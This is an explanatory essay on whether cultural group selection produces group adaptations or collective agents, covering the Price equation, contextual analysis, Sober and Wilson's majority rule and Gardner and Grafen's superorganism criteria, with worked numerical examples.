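# Does Cultural Group Selection Produce Group Adaptations and Collective Agents?

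## Cultural group selection and three claims about what it produces

Cultural group selection occurs when a socially learned trait becomes more or less common because culturally different groups differ in success. For example, if towns with honest courts grow while towns with corrupt courts empty out, honest courts become more common even if nobody changes their mind about courts. Researchers have used the idea mostly to explain why people cooperate with large numbers of strangers, on a scale unknown in other apes and monkeys. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson, who have built mathematical models of the process since the 1980s, contributed most to the idea's modern form. Few people doubt that the process sometimes occurs, but there is much less agreement about whether it produces customs that happen to help groups, customs that exist because they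 help groups, or groups that pursue goals of their own.

Charles Darwin proposed an early version of the idea in *The Descent of Man*. He wrote that a tribe with many brave, loyal and obedient members would defeat most others, "and this would be natural selection". Richerson, Boyd and Henrich explained in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002) why this argument runs into trouble when applied to genes. Selfish members do better than self-sacrificing ones inside every tribe, and people who move between tribes carry their genes with them, so tribes do not stay genetically different for long. Most biologists therefore think that selection between groups of non-relatives matters little in nature. Differences in customs can survive migration, because someone who marries into a new village can learn its customs, and their children will grow up with them.

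### Selection, culture, norms and institutions

Selection is a label for a pattern in many separate events. As Richerson and colleagues point out, no animal experiences selection. Each animal lives or dies, and breeds or fails to breed, for particular reasons in a particular place. If some types do better than others and pass on whatever made the difference to their descendants, the mix of types changes, and biologists call that change natural selection. Inheritance matters as much as success, because a village that wins a war through a lucky storm has no winning trait to pass on.

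Researchers in this tradition define culture as any information that people acquire from others and that might affect what they do. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists laws, gossip, technology, skills, scientific theories and rules of etiquette as examples. Cultural transmission is the passing of such information between people, whether or not they are related. It need not resemble gene copying. For example, a child may blend what two aunts taught her, and the mathematical models can allow for such blending.

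Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, defines a norm as a standard of behaviour that a group shares and whose violation provokes moral disapproval. Smith defines an institution as a mechanism that structures how people deal with one another and so changes what they gain or lose by cooperating. Institutions in this sense include gossip and taboos as well as courts and police forces. Behaviour can differ from the norm that prescribes it. For example, Mukogodo parents in Kenya say that they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. Competition between groups can act on a norm only through what people do.

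### How a custom spreads

Imagine a valley with ten villages of equal size that sometimes fight one another. In four of them, the villagers punish men who desert in battle. In the other six, deserters go unpunished. For cultural group selection to spread the punishment of deserters, the villages have to keep differing in whether they punish them, the difference has to affect how well the villages fare, and the villages that fare better have to pass their custom on.

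Punishment alone can keep the villages different. Suppose that a man loses 3 units of whatever he cares about by standing in the battle line, counting the risk of death, and 5 units if he is punished for running away. He will fight if everyone in his village punishes running, and run if nobody does. Each village will stay as it is, although the soil, the weapons and the people are the same in both. A state that maintains itself in this way is an equilibrium. Boyd and Richerson, whom Smith quotes on the point, observe that the same reasoning applies to any behaviour. If people punish those who fail to do something, and the punishment is worse than doing it, then each person is better off doing it, even if it is useless or harmful to the village.

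The difference between the villages starts to matter when they fight, because men who stand firm win battles. Once in a generation, a lenient village loses a war, and settlers from a punishing village take over its land and bring their own rules. The punishing villages go from four in ten to five, then to six, and after six generations they fill the valley. No villager switches from one custom to the other at any point. Under the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a trait's frequency into between-group and within-group parts, all of this change is between-group. Researchers call the process equilibrium selection because several stable ways of life exist at the start and competition between groups changes which of them are common.

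Success here means the success of the custom, which may not match the number of children its followers have. Smith gives the example of business firms. The practices of a failed company may disappear with it, but its employees find other jobs and probably have as many children as they would have otherwise.

The models differ over what keeps groups culturally different, and Smith sorts them into three kinds. In the "maladaptive" version, people conform to the majority around them even when doing so is disadvantageous, and whole groups end up with customs that their members would be better off without. In the "normative" version, people follow the custom because others punish them if they do not, as in the valley. The "mechanism-neutral" version leaves the psychology open and allows a custom that is disadvantageous within the group to persist only as long as competition with other groups continues.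 Smith considers the experimental evidence for widespread conformity rather weak, at least for cooperation. In the model in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, too, norm reinforcement keeps groups culturally different.

The normative version also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why anyone would punish a deserter. Punishment takes effort and makes enemies, so each villager would rather leave it to the neighbours. Villagers would have a reason to punish if others punished them for failing to, but *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this a questionable assumption about real people. It explores whether ordinary punishment of free riders could sustain cooperation without any selection between groups. Villagers could also let whoever catches a deserter keep his cattle. Smith notes that many communities that share a fishery or an irrigation system have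 a similar rule and pay those who punish out of the fines.

### The forms of competition between groups

War is only one way for groups to compete. Boyd and Richerson (2010) distinguish three forms of competition in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* restates them as the differential survival of groups, the copying of successful groups, and migration towards successful groups.

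Some customs are more likely to spread by copying between groups, and others by the survival of the groups that have them. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with two things that a "gang", a local group of lobster fishers, might have. Radios might spread by imitation, because anybody in a neighbouring gang can see the antenna. Outsiders cannot see a good bookkeeping system and may never copy it, but it can still spread if gangs that fail to develop one tend to fold and gangs that have one grow or multiply.

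Selection through group survival is usually slower than the other routes. Smith estimates that a trait needs 500 years or more to spread through conflict between groups, and adds that copying and migration can be faster. Selection through conflict does not require the losers to die, since the winners often absorb them.

Copying has a different weakness. Outsiders may see that their neighbours prosper but not why, so they may copy the wrong thing or copy everything. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares cultural transmission to contagion, because a trait can pass from person to person whether or not it benefits its carriers.

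Migration spreads customs when people leave groups that are doing badly and adopt the customs of the groups they join. A farming family might leave a village where nobody repairs the irrigation canal for one where every household owes three days of digging a year. If the family digs, the rule gains a household and the old village loses one. If many families arrive and none dig, the rule may collapse. So migration spreads a custom only if something, such as punishment or a wish to fit in, leads newcomers to follow it.

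In the models of copying and migration, people look for what benefits them, and the comparison they make matters a good deal. They are led towards a better group's customs when they compare that group with their own. But as Smith observes, comparing themselves with the richest person in their own group often leads them away from such customs, because the people who do best inside a cooperative group may be those who leave the work to others.

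*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* divides the forms of cultural group selection differently, into faster population growth, copying by neighbours, and direct conflict, and leaves out migration. It sets direct conflict apart because only this form predicts that people will behave differently when a rival group confronts them. Under the other forms, a cooperative group gains whether or not a rival is present.

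### Three claims

All these forms of competition can change which customs are common. People draw conclusions of quite different strength from this, so it helps to name each one.

- The benefit claim: competition between groups spreads traits that benefit groups.
- The adaptation claim: competition between groups produces group adaptations, meaning traits that exist because they benefited groups.
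- The agency claim: competition between groups turns groups into agents, which form judgements and goals at the level of the group and act on them.

Finding a custom that benefits a group is not enough to establish even the benefit claim. The elders of all ten villages might have started punishing deserters so that they could keep the deserters' cattle. The villages would fight better as a result, but competition between them would not have produced the custom. Smith describes a real case in which a useful rule arose without a rival group. After overfishing in the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish village of Alanya developed a new system of fishing rights through a decade of trial and error.

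The benefit claim can hold while the adaptation claim fails. Suppose the four punishing villages also have stone granaries, and win their wars because they can feed their fighters through the winter. Their settlers bring all their customs with them, including the punishment of deserters. The punishment helps a little by keeping a few more men in line, but it never decides a war. Competition between villages has then spread a custom that benefits villages, but the custom would have spread just as far if it had been useless, so its benefit does not explain why it spread through the valley. For this reason, *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions* sets a stricter test, and counts a rule as a group-level cultural adaptation only if selection on groups produced it for its specific effects.

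In a mixed case, the elders' interest in cattle might keep the custom going within each village while wars spread it between villages. Authors disagree about how much selection within groups a definition of group adaptation should allow, and whether the custom exists because it benefited villages depends on that definition.

The adaptation claim can hold while the agency claim fails, as in a version of the example without granaries, where villages win because their men stand firm. Over some centuries, villages that hit on a better version of the rule, such as quicker trials or heavier penalties for leaders who run, replace villages with a worse one. The rule exists in its present form because it helped villages win. But nobody in any village has to think about what is good for the village, and there may be no council. A man fights because he fears the penalty, his neighbour reports deserters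 because informers get a goat, and wars begin when two families quarrel over a well. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* shows how a group can go to war through decisions of this kind, which individuals make to maximise their own fitness, without representing the fate of the group.

The village would come closer to being an agent if its members could reach judgements collectively. For example, an assembly might decide whether to fight, notice that the penalties are driving young men out of the valley, and change the rule. Philosophers disagree about what else a group needs to be an agent. But such an assembly could also exist in a village that never had a rival, so the existence of a group agent doesn't prove that groups competed.

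### Who makes which claim

Boyd states the benefit claim most carefully. In a passage that Smith quotes, he writes that "norms maintained by self-interest will tend to be group beneficial", and he denies that the theory predicts altruists. Smith accepts that larger and better-organised groups have often displaced others, but suspects that self-interested people design many of the useful rules themselves. The adaptation claim is common among researchers who study what institutions are for, including Richerson and colleagues, who write of "group selected cultural institutions" and think that human social instincts evolved alongside them. *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions* looks for adaptations of this kind in Maine's blueberry industry. The agency claim is seldom stated explicitly. The closest thesis is that human societies are becoming higher-level individuals, as groups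 of cells once became animals, although a society might be an individual in that sense and still lack judgements and goals. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, attributes versions of this thesis to Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, who write of a transition to cultural superorganisms, and to Andersson and Czárán, who compare early human groups to the first living cells. Nejad Kourki rejects it, and so does Daniel McShea, who doubts that societies reproduce often enough for selection to build complex adaptations in them. Kim Sterelny's scepticism is more basic, since he gives cultural group selection itself only a minor part in human adaptation.

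## Telling a group adaptation from an accidental group benefit

Biologists ran into the problem of accidental group benefits in animals long before anyone raised it about villages and their customs. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. Suppose that fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones. After enough generations most deer will be fast, and the herd will lose few members to predators. The herd benefits, but its low losses are only the sum of many individual escapes, and each deer is fast because its fast ancestors outlived their slower neighbours. That makes it a herd of fleet deer, whereas a fleet herd would have some trait that exists because it protects herds. For example, a few deer might stand guard at some risk to themselves while the others graze,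 because herds with guards outlasted herds without them.

*Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (Sober and Wilson 2011) uses this contrast to define adaptation. A trait is an adaptation for doing something only if selection favoured the trait because it did that thing. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson think Williams was wrong to dismiss group selection, but they want its critics and supporters to share his idea of adaptation. Two of Williams's own examples show what the definition excludes. Worms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because they feed worms. A flying fish would die if it never fell back into the water, but it falls because it has mass, and there were never weightless fish for selection to eliminate. Because the definition depends on a trait's history, a trait can also remain an adaptation after it stops being useful.

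A group adaptation is a trait that evolved because selection between groups favoured having it. Sober and Wilson infer from this that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, which they call Williams' Principle. To apply the principle, we need to know when selection acts on groups, and biologists have two ways of measuring this that sometimes give different results.

### What selection acts on, what benefits and what has the adaptation

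Part of the long dispute over group selection arose because people used the same words to ask different questions. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, separates four of these questions in *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised 2024). The first is which entity selection acts on. Lloyd follows the philosopher David Hull in calling this entity the interactor, meaning one that interacts with its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure changes what gets copied. The other three are what gets copied, who benefits in the long run, and which entity ends up with adaptations.

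The answers can differ for a single process. In the valley where stone granaries decide the wars, the village is the interactor because villages win and lose wars as wholes. But the village has no adaptation for keeping men in the battle line, because the punishment of deserters spread only because it accompanied the granaries. The biologist Richard Dawkins holds that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution, although he agrees that organisms have adaptations. By the same reasoning, one could say that the customs are the ultimate beneficiaries here, whatever happens to the villages.

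According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the most common error is to infer that groups have adaptations from the fact that selection acts on them. Williams himself had treated group selection and group adaptation as one question. He was arguing against Vero Wynne-Edwards, who thought that animals restrain their breeding for the good of the population, and both men counted a process as group selection only if it gave groups adaptations. The geneticist Sewall Wright complained in 1980 that critics of group selection had refuted only "group selection for group advantage" but had gone on to conclude that practically all selection acts on genes. John Maynard Smith, one of these critics, conceded in 1987 that he might be partly responsible for the confusion.

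The word "adaptation" is ambiguous as well. In a weak sense, any trait that spreads through selection is an adaptation. Lloyd's example is the peppered moth, whose dark form became common as its environment became industrial. Dark moths already existed, and selection only made more of them. In a stronger sense, which Williams preferred, an adaptation is a well-engineered trait that many rounds of selection have built up. The beaks of Darwin's finches are adaptations in this sense, because they have shapes that no ancestor had.

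The same distinction applies to customs. The spread of punishment through the valley is like the moth case because the custom already existed. Only gradual improvement of the rule, such as trials becoming quicker over time, would show that competition between groups can build an institution.

### Splitting the change with the Price equation

To find out how much selection there was between groups, biologists usually begin with the Price equation. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives a form of it that suits a population divided into groups:

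change in the overall share = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of group i that carries the trait, Δpᵢ is the change in that share, and wᵢ is the group's average success divided by the average success in the whole population. The covariance is positive if groups with many carriers do better than groups with few. E is the average over groups, so the second term is the average change within groups, weighted by each group's success.

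In a hypothetical case, two groups have 100 animals each. In one group 80 animals carry the trait and in the other 20 do, so the overall share is 0.50. Each animal leaves offspring in its own group that match it on the trait, and then dies.

In case A the carriers are altruists. Each altruist gives up 0.4 offspring, and its help adds 2 offspring to the group's total, spread evenly over all 100 members. An animal's expected number of offspring is therefore 1 + 2 × (the share of altruists in its group), minus 0.4 if it is an altruist. In the group with 80 altruists, an altruist leaves 2.2 offspring and a selfish animal 2.6. In the group with 20, an altruist leaves 1.0 and a selfish animal 1.4.

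After one generation, the group with many altruists has grown to 228 animals, of which 176 (77%) are altruists. The other group has grown to 132, of which 20 (15%) are altruists. The altruists' share has fallen in both groups, but there are now 196 altruists among 360 animals, so their share of the whole population has risen from 0.50 to 0.544. The Price equation splits this rise into +0.080 between groups and −0.036 within them. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) illustrates the same pattern in microbes, with free riders increasing their share of every group while cooperation becomes more common overall.

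*Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* stresses that selection depends on doing better than one's neighbours, however well one does in absolute terms. In case A, this explains why altruists lose ground inside each group. An altruist in the group with more altruists leaves more offspring than any animal in the other group, but fewer than its selfish neighbours. The principle doesn't explain why altruists increase overall, because that depends on comparing animals in different groups, which never meet.

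In case B the carriers are fast deer. A fast deer leaves 1.5 offspring and a slow deer 1.0, whichever herd they live in. The herd with 80 fast deer grows to 140 and the other to 110. Fast deer are now 150 of 250, a share of 0.60. The Price equation splits the increase in their share into +0.064 within herds and +0.036 between them, although a deer's herd has no effect on how many offspring it leaves.

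The +0.036 reflects only how the fast deer happened to be distributed among the herds. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) weights selection between groups by the fraction of a trait's variation that lies between groups. That fraction is 0.36 here, so the equation assigns 36% of the change to selection between herds. If each herd had started with 50 fast deer, the share of fast deer would still have risen to 0.60, but the between-group part would have been zero.

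Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, discusses an example of Sober's with the same structure, in which tall organisms do better than short ones in any group. He concludes that the Price equation, used in this simple way, detects group selection where most people would say there is none.

### Separating the group's effect from the individual's

The biologists Heisler and Damuth proposed a remedy in 1987, which they took from the social sciences. Their method, contextual analysis, treats the make-up of a group as a property of each of its members, so that every deer has a speed of its own and also a herd with a certain share of fast deer. A regression then estimates how each property predicts the number of offspring while holding the other fixed:

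fitness = constant + b₁ × own trait + b₂ × share of carriers in the group

The number b₂ is the group effect. We can find it by imagining that an animal changes groups but keeps its own trait. In case A, an altruist that moves from the group with 20% altruists to the group with 80% goes from 1.0 offspring to 2.2. It gains 1.2 offspring from a difference of 0.6 in the share of altruists, so the group effect is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. A selfish animal gains the same amount. In case B, a fast deer leaves 1.5 offspring before and after the move, so the group effect is 0.

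Contextual analysis can also split the total change into two parts. One is the group effect times the variation between groups, and the other is the effect of the animal's own trait times the variation among all the animals, each divided by average fitness.

| | Case A: altruism | Case B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in the share of carriers | +0.044 | +0.100 |
| Price equation, between groups | +0.080 | +0.036 |
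| Price equation, within groups | −0.036 | +0.064 |
| Contextual analysis, group's make-up | +0.100 | 0 |
| Contextual analysis, own trait | −0.056 | +0.100 |

The methods differ in case A too, because they account differently for the fitness that altruists give up. The group with more altruists loses more fitness this way, which slows its growth. The Price equation subtracts that loss from the group's success, while contextual analysis assigns all of it to the altruists.

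*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) argues that treating the two methods as alternatives makes no sense, because contextual analysis is the Price equation with a more specific model of fitness added. The mathematics is right, and both methods give the same total. But anyone who wants to state the amount of group selection in case B still has to choose between 0.036 and 0.

Sober and Wilson would keep the between-group test but change what counts as a group. In their version of case B, all the zebras in a herd run at the same speed, so all the differences in success are between herds. They argue that such a herd isn't a group with respect to running speed, because no zebra's success depends on how fast the others run. The same herd might be a group with respect to keeping watch. Similarly, a village might be a group with respect to punishing deserters, which affects everyone's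 safety, but not with respect to a toothache remedy that helps only those who use it. This reply deals with case B, but applying it requires already knowing whether members affect one another, which is what contextual analysis estimates. Okasha therefore describes contextual analysis as a way of finding out which groups exist in Sober and Wilson's sense.

A group effect in a regression may also be caused by something other than the trait being studied. Suppose that in case B the herd with 80 fast deer has better pasture, which gives every deer in it another 0.6 offspring. The regression would show a group effect of 1, although the speed of the other deer still doesn't affect how many offspring a deer has. The granaries would mislead a researcher in the same way if all the punishing villages had them. Heisler and Damuth warned that contextual analysis "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships"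 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*).

The method also needs information about the individuals inside groups, which is often missing. After people introduced the myxoma virus to Australia to kill rabbits, it gradually became less deadly. Some biologists credited selection among individual viruses, others credited selection among the virus populations of different rabbits, and models of both kinds predicted the decline. Lloyd pointed out that nobody could do the analysis because nobody knew whether the viruses infecting a single rabbit were all of one type or mixed. She partly blamed Williams, who had advised biologists to assume the simplest form of selection unless the evidence ruled it out. Biologists who follow this advice may never collect that evidence. Williams nonetheless wrote in a review of her book that her account of group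 selection made "more sense than any other I have seen".

### When all groups are equally productive

Contextual analysis also gives an odd result when every group produces the same number of offspring. In Okasha's example, fifty animals live in five groups of ten. The groups contain 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 small animals, and the rest are large. Each group leaves exactly 20 offspring, perhaps because food is limited, and the large animals produce more than their share of these offspring. In one generation, the proportion of small animals falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

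The Price equation attributes the whole change of −0.21 to selection within groups, since no group outgrows another. Contextual analysis splits it into −0.35 for the animals' own size and +0.14 for the make-up of their groups. The group term is positive because any animal does better with fewer large rivals. A large animal leaves about 2.2 offspring in a group with nine large members, but 6 in a group where it is the only one. The result counts as group selection for small animals under contextual analysis, even though all groups do equally well.

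Okasha accepts this result. He says a group's success can mean the number of individuals it contributes to the next generation or the number of new groups it founds. Group selection clearly requires groups to differ in success when success is counted in new groups, but he thinks this is less obvious when it is counted in individuals, as it is in both methods. He adds that people who define groups by their members' influence on one another, as Sober and Wilson do, ought to regard that influence as the mark of group selection too. Sober and Wilson disagree, and told him they see no group selection in such cases. Okasha admits that neither side has a decisive argument, because anyone can stipulate what "group selection" means. The earlier version of Lloyd's entry, drawing on his later work, reports that neither method separates the causes properly in every kind of selection.

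In this case, the Price equation gives the better answer about group adaptation, because a trait can't have spread by making groups do better if all groups do equally well. Contextual analysis gives the better answer in case B. To identify a group adaptation, it therefore makes sense to check both that groups with the trait did better and that they did so because of the trait's effect on the group.

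### Why selection between groups is not enough

Even both signs together do not establish a group adaptation, because selection within groups can outweigh selection between them. Suppose altruism in case A reduces an altruist's offspring by 1.0 instead of 0.4. The group with many altruists still grows faster, and the between-group part of the change is still positive, at +0.060. But the within-group part is now −0.107, so the overall share of altruists falls from 0.50 to 0.453. If altruism went on declining until it disappeared, universal selfishness would have evolved in spite of group selection. Sober and Wilson say it would be absurd to call that selfishness a group adaptation just because group selection occurred along the way.

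The two parts cancel out when the cost is 0.72, which is the benefit of 2 multiplied by 0.36, the fraction of the variation that lies between the groups. Biologists call this relationship Hamilton's rule. Helping spreads if the benefit, multiplied by a measure of how alike the helper and the helped are, exceeds the cost. The measure is high whenever altruists live mostly with other altruists, even if they aren't related.

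At the original cost of 0.4, altruism becomes more common in the first generation, but this alone doesn't make it a group adaptation. If the two groups stay apart and nothing else changes, the share of altruists in each group keeps shrinking until none are left. The faster growth of one group only delays this. For altruism to last, something has to renew the differences between groups. This can happen if new groups form regularly and altruists again live mostly with other altruists.

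Sober and Wilson therefore judge whether a trait is a group adaptation by how common it ends up. They ask how common it would become if selection acted only between groups, and how common if selection acted only within them. For altruism, the answers are 100% and zero. If altruism reaches or comes close to 100%, it is a group adaptation, even if selfish individuals had an advantage within groups the whole time.

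A trait can be a group adaptation without being altruistic. Sober and Wilson note that selection between groups can also determine which of several stable states spreads, and cite Boyd and Richerson's work on punishment. In the valley, the custom does not become less common inside a punishing village, so selection within the village does not oppose competition between villages. If villages win wars because of the punishment, it can count as a group adaptation by this standard.

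If a population settles at around half altruists and half selfish individuals, Sober and Wilson call the result a compromise and leave open whether it is an adaptation of the group, the individuals, both or neither. The biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen use a stricter definition, under which groups have adaptations only if selection within them has effectively stopped.

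## How much internal competition an adapted group can contain

In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen start by observing that the parts of an organism all seem to serve one purpose, which many biologists describe as maximising inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on the reproductive success of all its relatives, including itself, with close relatives counting for more than distant ones. Biologists can often predict an animal's behaviour by treating it as an agent that tries to maximise its inclusive fitness, even if the animal knows nothing about it. Gardner and Grafen ask when we can treat a group in the same way.

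### The group as a maximising agent

An optimization program, a device borrowed from economics, makes the question precise. It consists of a strategy, the set of strategies available to the agent, and an objective function, which scores each strategy by how well it achieves the agent's goal. A strategy is optimal if no available strategy scores higher.

In Gardner and Grafen's version, the agent is the group. Its strategy is its phenotype, meaning its observable features, such as the shape of its nest or the number of members that stand guard. The available strategies are all the phenotypes a group could have, and the objective function is the group's expected reproductive success. Gardner and Grafen say they chose this objective largely arbitrarily, following earlier writers on superorganisms. Some other objective might suit more kinds of groups, but nobody had found one.

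Anyone can write down an optimization program for anything, even one in which a sand dune maximizes its height. The program is informative only if natural selection changes the population as we would expect from the program. Gardner and Grafen test this in a mathematical model in which animals live in groups of equal size and interact only within them. The genes of a group's members determine the group's phenotype, which determines its expected reproductive success. The model leaves out mutation and other processes that tend to erode adaptations, so its conditions are favorable to group adaptation.

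### Six links between selection and optimization

Gardner and Grafen then look for six logical links between the program and the genetics. In these links, "scope for selection" means that selection is expected to change how common some gene is, and "potential for positive selection" means that at least one new genetic variant would spread after appearing in very small numbers.

| Link | Clonal groups | Competition repressed | Groups in general |
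|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, there is no scope for selection | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| II. If all groups are optimal, there is no potential for positive selection | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, there is no scope for selection | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, there is potential for positive selection | Holds | Fails | Fails |
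| V. If groups differ in how good their phenotypes are, the change in each gene equals its covariance with the relative success of groups | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| VI. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, all groups are optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The members of a clonal group are genetically identical, as the cells of an animal's body nearly are, so a gene can only become more common if the groups that have it do better than other groups. A mutation that improves the group therefore spreads, and selection favours improvements for as long as any are available. Gardner and Grafen found no mathematical difference in this respect between a clonal group and a single organism.

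Where competition is repressed, members may differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success. They can still differ greatly in how many offspring they actually have. For example, a colony could have one queen and many sterile workers if chance decided which larva became the queen. Since no gene can spread at the expense of other members' genes, selection again acts only between groups, and four of the links hold.

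Links IV and VI fail because a gene that would improve a group may help only when other members carry it too. Imagine animals that live in groups of four and warn each other of predators. With the usual alarm call, each animal leaves 1 offspring. A mutation produces a better call, and a group in which all four animals use it would leave 1.5 offspring per member. But animals with different calls misunderstand each other, so each member of a mixed group leaves only 0.8. The first mutant is born among three animals with the old call, so its group does badly and the mutation disappears. All the groups remain equally suboptimal although a better group is possible, which contradicts link IV. Link VI also fails because the population is stable but not optimal. In a clonal population, the mutant would share its group with three other mutants, and the new call would spread.

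Gardner and Grafen write that link IV fails under repression, although at one point in their appendix they call it only "not proven". The alarm calls show that the link can fail.

The altruism example from the previous section shows how these links fail for groups in general. A group made up entirely of altruists is optimal, with 2.6 offspring per member. If every group is like this and one selfish mutant appears in a group with 99 altruists, the mutant leaves 2.98 offspring, more than any altruist in the population, so link II fails. Link V also fails, because the covariance between altruism and group success was +0.080 but the share of altruists rose by only 0.044. When altruists gave up more offspring, the covariance was still positive at +0.060 but altruists became less common, so a prediction based on what was good for the groups would have got even the direction of evolution wrong.

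Gardner and Grafen conclude that the idea of group adaptation is fully justified for clonal groups, partly justified where competition is repressed, and otherwise unjustified. They accept group adaptation where selection within groups has a negligible effect on how traits evolve, since no real species would qualify if they required zero selection. The theory of individual adaptation likewise relies on an idealisation. It assumes that genes have a fair chance of getting into eggs and sperm, although a few genes get in more often than their fair share.

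Their main example is the honeybee. Workers stop each other from reproducing, which represses competition almost completely, and most colony traits make sense as ways of increasing the colony's success. Worker sterility is not enough for group adaptation, because workers may still be in conflict over the ratio of males to females that the colony raises. It is also not necessary, since a clonal group in which every member breeds can have group adaptations. Gardner (2017) keeps to the strict view that the idea of a superorganism is valid only if there are no conflicts of interest within the group.

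### The majority rule

Sober and Wilson allow much more internal competition. They call a trait a group adaptation if group selection "dominated" its evolution, and an individual adaptation if selection within groups did. They compare this to how population geneticists ask whether selection or chance dominated a trait's evolution. The philosopher Ellen Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, interprets the rule as requiring more than half the total force of selection to act between groups.

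The altruism example passes this test at its original cost. The between-group part of the change was +0.080 and the within-group part was −0.036, so about 69% of the total force acted between groups. Sober and Wilson would call altruism a group adaptation if it then spread to the whole population.

It fails Gardner and Grafen's test because selfish animals did better than altruists in every mixed group. Selection within groups stops once everyone is an altruist, but only because no selfish animals are left. Nothing about the groups prevents a new selfish mutant from doing better than its neighbours. Gardner and Grafen would still call altruism an adaptation, but of the individual altruist, whose help goes mostly to others with the same gene and so increases its inclusive fitness.

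The two rules also classify different things. Sober and Wilson assess each trait separately, so a group could have an adaptation for defence while its members compete over food. The six links apply to all genes, so they are a test of whether the whole group behaves like a single organism. This suits Gardner and Grafen, who think that adaptations must serve a common purpose. Sober and Wilson want a concept that allows for conflict, because a trait that is good for a group can be bad for the members that have it. *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* similarly treats internal competition as a matter of degree, stating that selection at lower levels "tends to" undermine adaptation at higher ones.

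Both rules have trouble with their thresholds. Gardner and Grafen don't say how little selection is negligible, and Clarke doubts that anyone could construct a test to settle the matter. The majority rule relies on the size of the between-group part, which can depend on how individuals happen to be distributed. In the earlier deer example, 36% of the variation in speed lay between herds. If it had been 60%, the Price equation would have attributed 60% of the change to selection between herds. Speed would then have passed the majority rule, although no deer benefits from having fast neighbours. Sober and Wilson can avoid this result by denying that a herd is a group with respect to speed, as they do for zebras.

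### Are Gardner and Grafen inconsistent?

Sober and Wilson also accuse their opponents of treating individuals and groups unequally. In Gardner and Grafen's framework, individuals always have adaptations, however strong selection between groups is, while groups have them only in special circumstances.

Suppose animals with a certain trait do exactly as well as the other members of their group, but groups with more of these animals do better. The trait then spreads through the whole population by group selection alone. According to Sober and Wilson, the framework still implies that the trait is an individual adaptation, because it has the higher inclusive fitness. This violates Williams' Principle. They also ask why we need two labels if one of them applies to every adaptation.

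Clarke restates the accusation as a conflict between four commitments:

1. Adaptation at a level requires selection at that level (Williams' Principle).
2. Adaptation at a level requires that there is no selection at the level below.
3. Adaptation always occurs at the level of the individual organism.
4. Groups can have adaptations.

Suppose that a group has adaptations, as the fourth commitment allows. The third commitment implies that its members also have adaptations, and the first then implies that selection acts on individuals. Since individuals are the level below groups, the second commitment implies that the group cannot have adaptations, which contradicts the supposition.

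Clarke replies that the argument works only if "individual selection" means the same thing throughout. The term can mean selection within groups, which compares an animal with the other members of its group, or selection on individuals in the whole population, which compares all carriers of a trait with all non-carriers, regardless of group. In the altruism example, individual selection disfavored altruism within groups (−0.036) but favored it across the whole population (+0.044).

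The contradiction disappears if the first two commitments are about selection within and between groups, and the third is about selection in the whole population. A clonal group can then have adaptations because there is no selection within it. Its members also have adaptations in a different sense, since animals with the favoured genes do better on average than animals without them.

Clarke calls this a rather radical interpretation and notes that Gardner and Grafen never say they are using two senses. However, their definitions seem to support it. They define natural selection as the covariance between genes and success across all individuals in the population, and only then split it into within-group and between-group parts. Gardner's later definition also covers fitness differences between individuals both within and between groups.

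But this way out makes the third commitment much less interesting. As Clarke notes, nobody denies that a trait spreads only if its carriers do better on average. The average also doesn't show why altruists succeed, which is that many of them live in groups with many other altruists. Sober and Wilson therefore have little use for a kind of adaptation that includes both altruism and selfishness whenever they spread.

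Gardner and Grafen say in turn that it is a logical error to think that selection at several levels, including within groups, leads to group adaptations. Sober and Wilson answer that this would be an error only if they thought such selection always does. They think it sometimes does, as with altruism.

### Is policing a group adaptation?

Policing is any mechanism that suppresses competition within a group, such as honeybee workers eating eggs that other workers have laid. Both sides agree that policing can make group adaptations possible, but they disagree about whether policing can itself be a group adaptation.

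Sober and Wilson say that punishing cheats can be a group adaptation. If punishers bear the burden of punishing while the whole group benefits, they do worse than other members of their group, so punishment can spread only if groups with punishers do better than groups without them. If punishment becomes universal or nearly so, it is a group adaptation by the majority rule.

Gardner and Grafen say that policing causes group adaptation and so cannot be an example of it. By their definition, a group has no adaptations until something has stopped the competition inside it. They explain policing by the interests of the individuals that do it. A honeybee worker is less closely related to other workers' offspring than to the queen's, so by eating the workers' eggs she helps her closer relatives. Her interests need not match the colony's. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Clarke cites, calls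 this kind of process a "crane of coercion", because conflict within the colony produces the policing that suppresses it.

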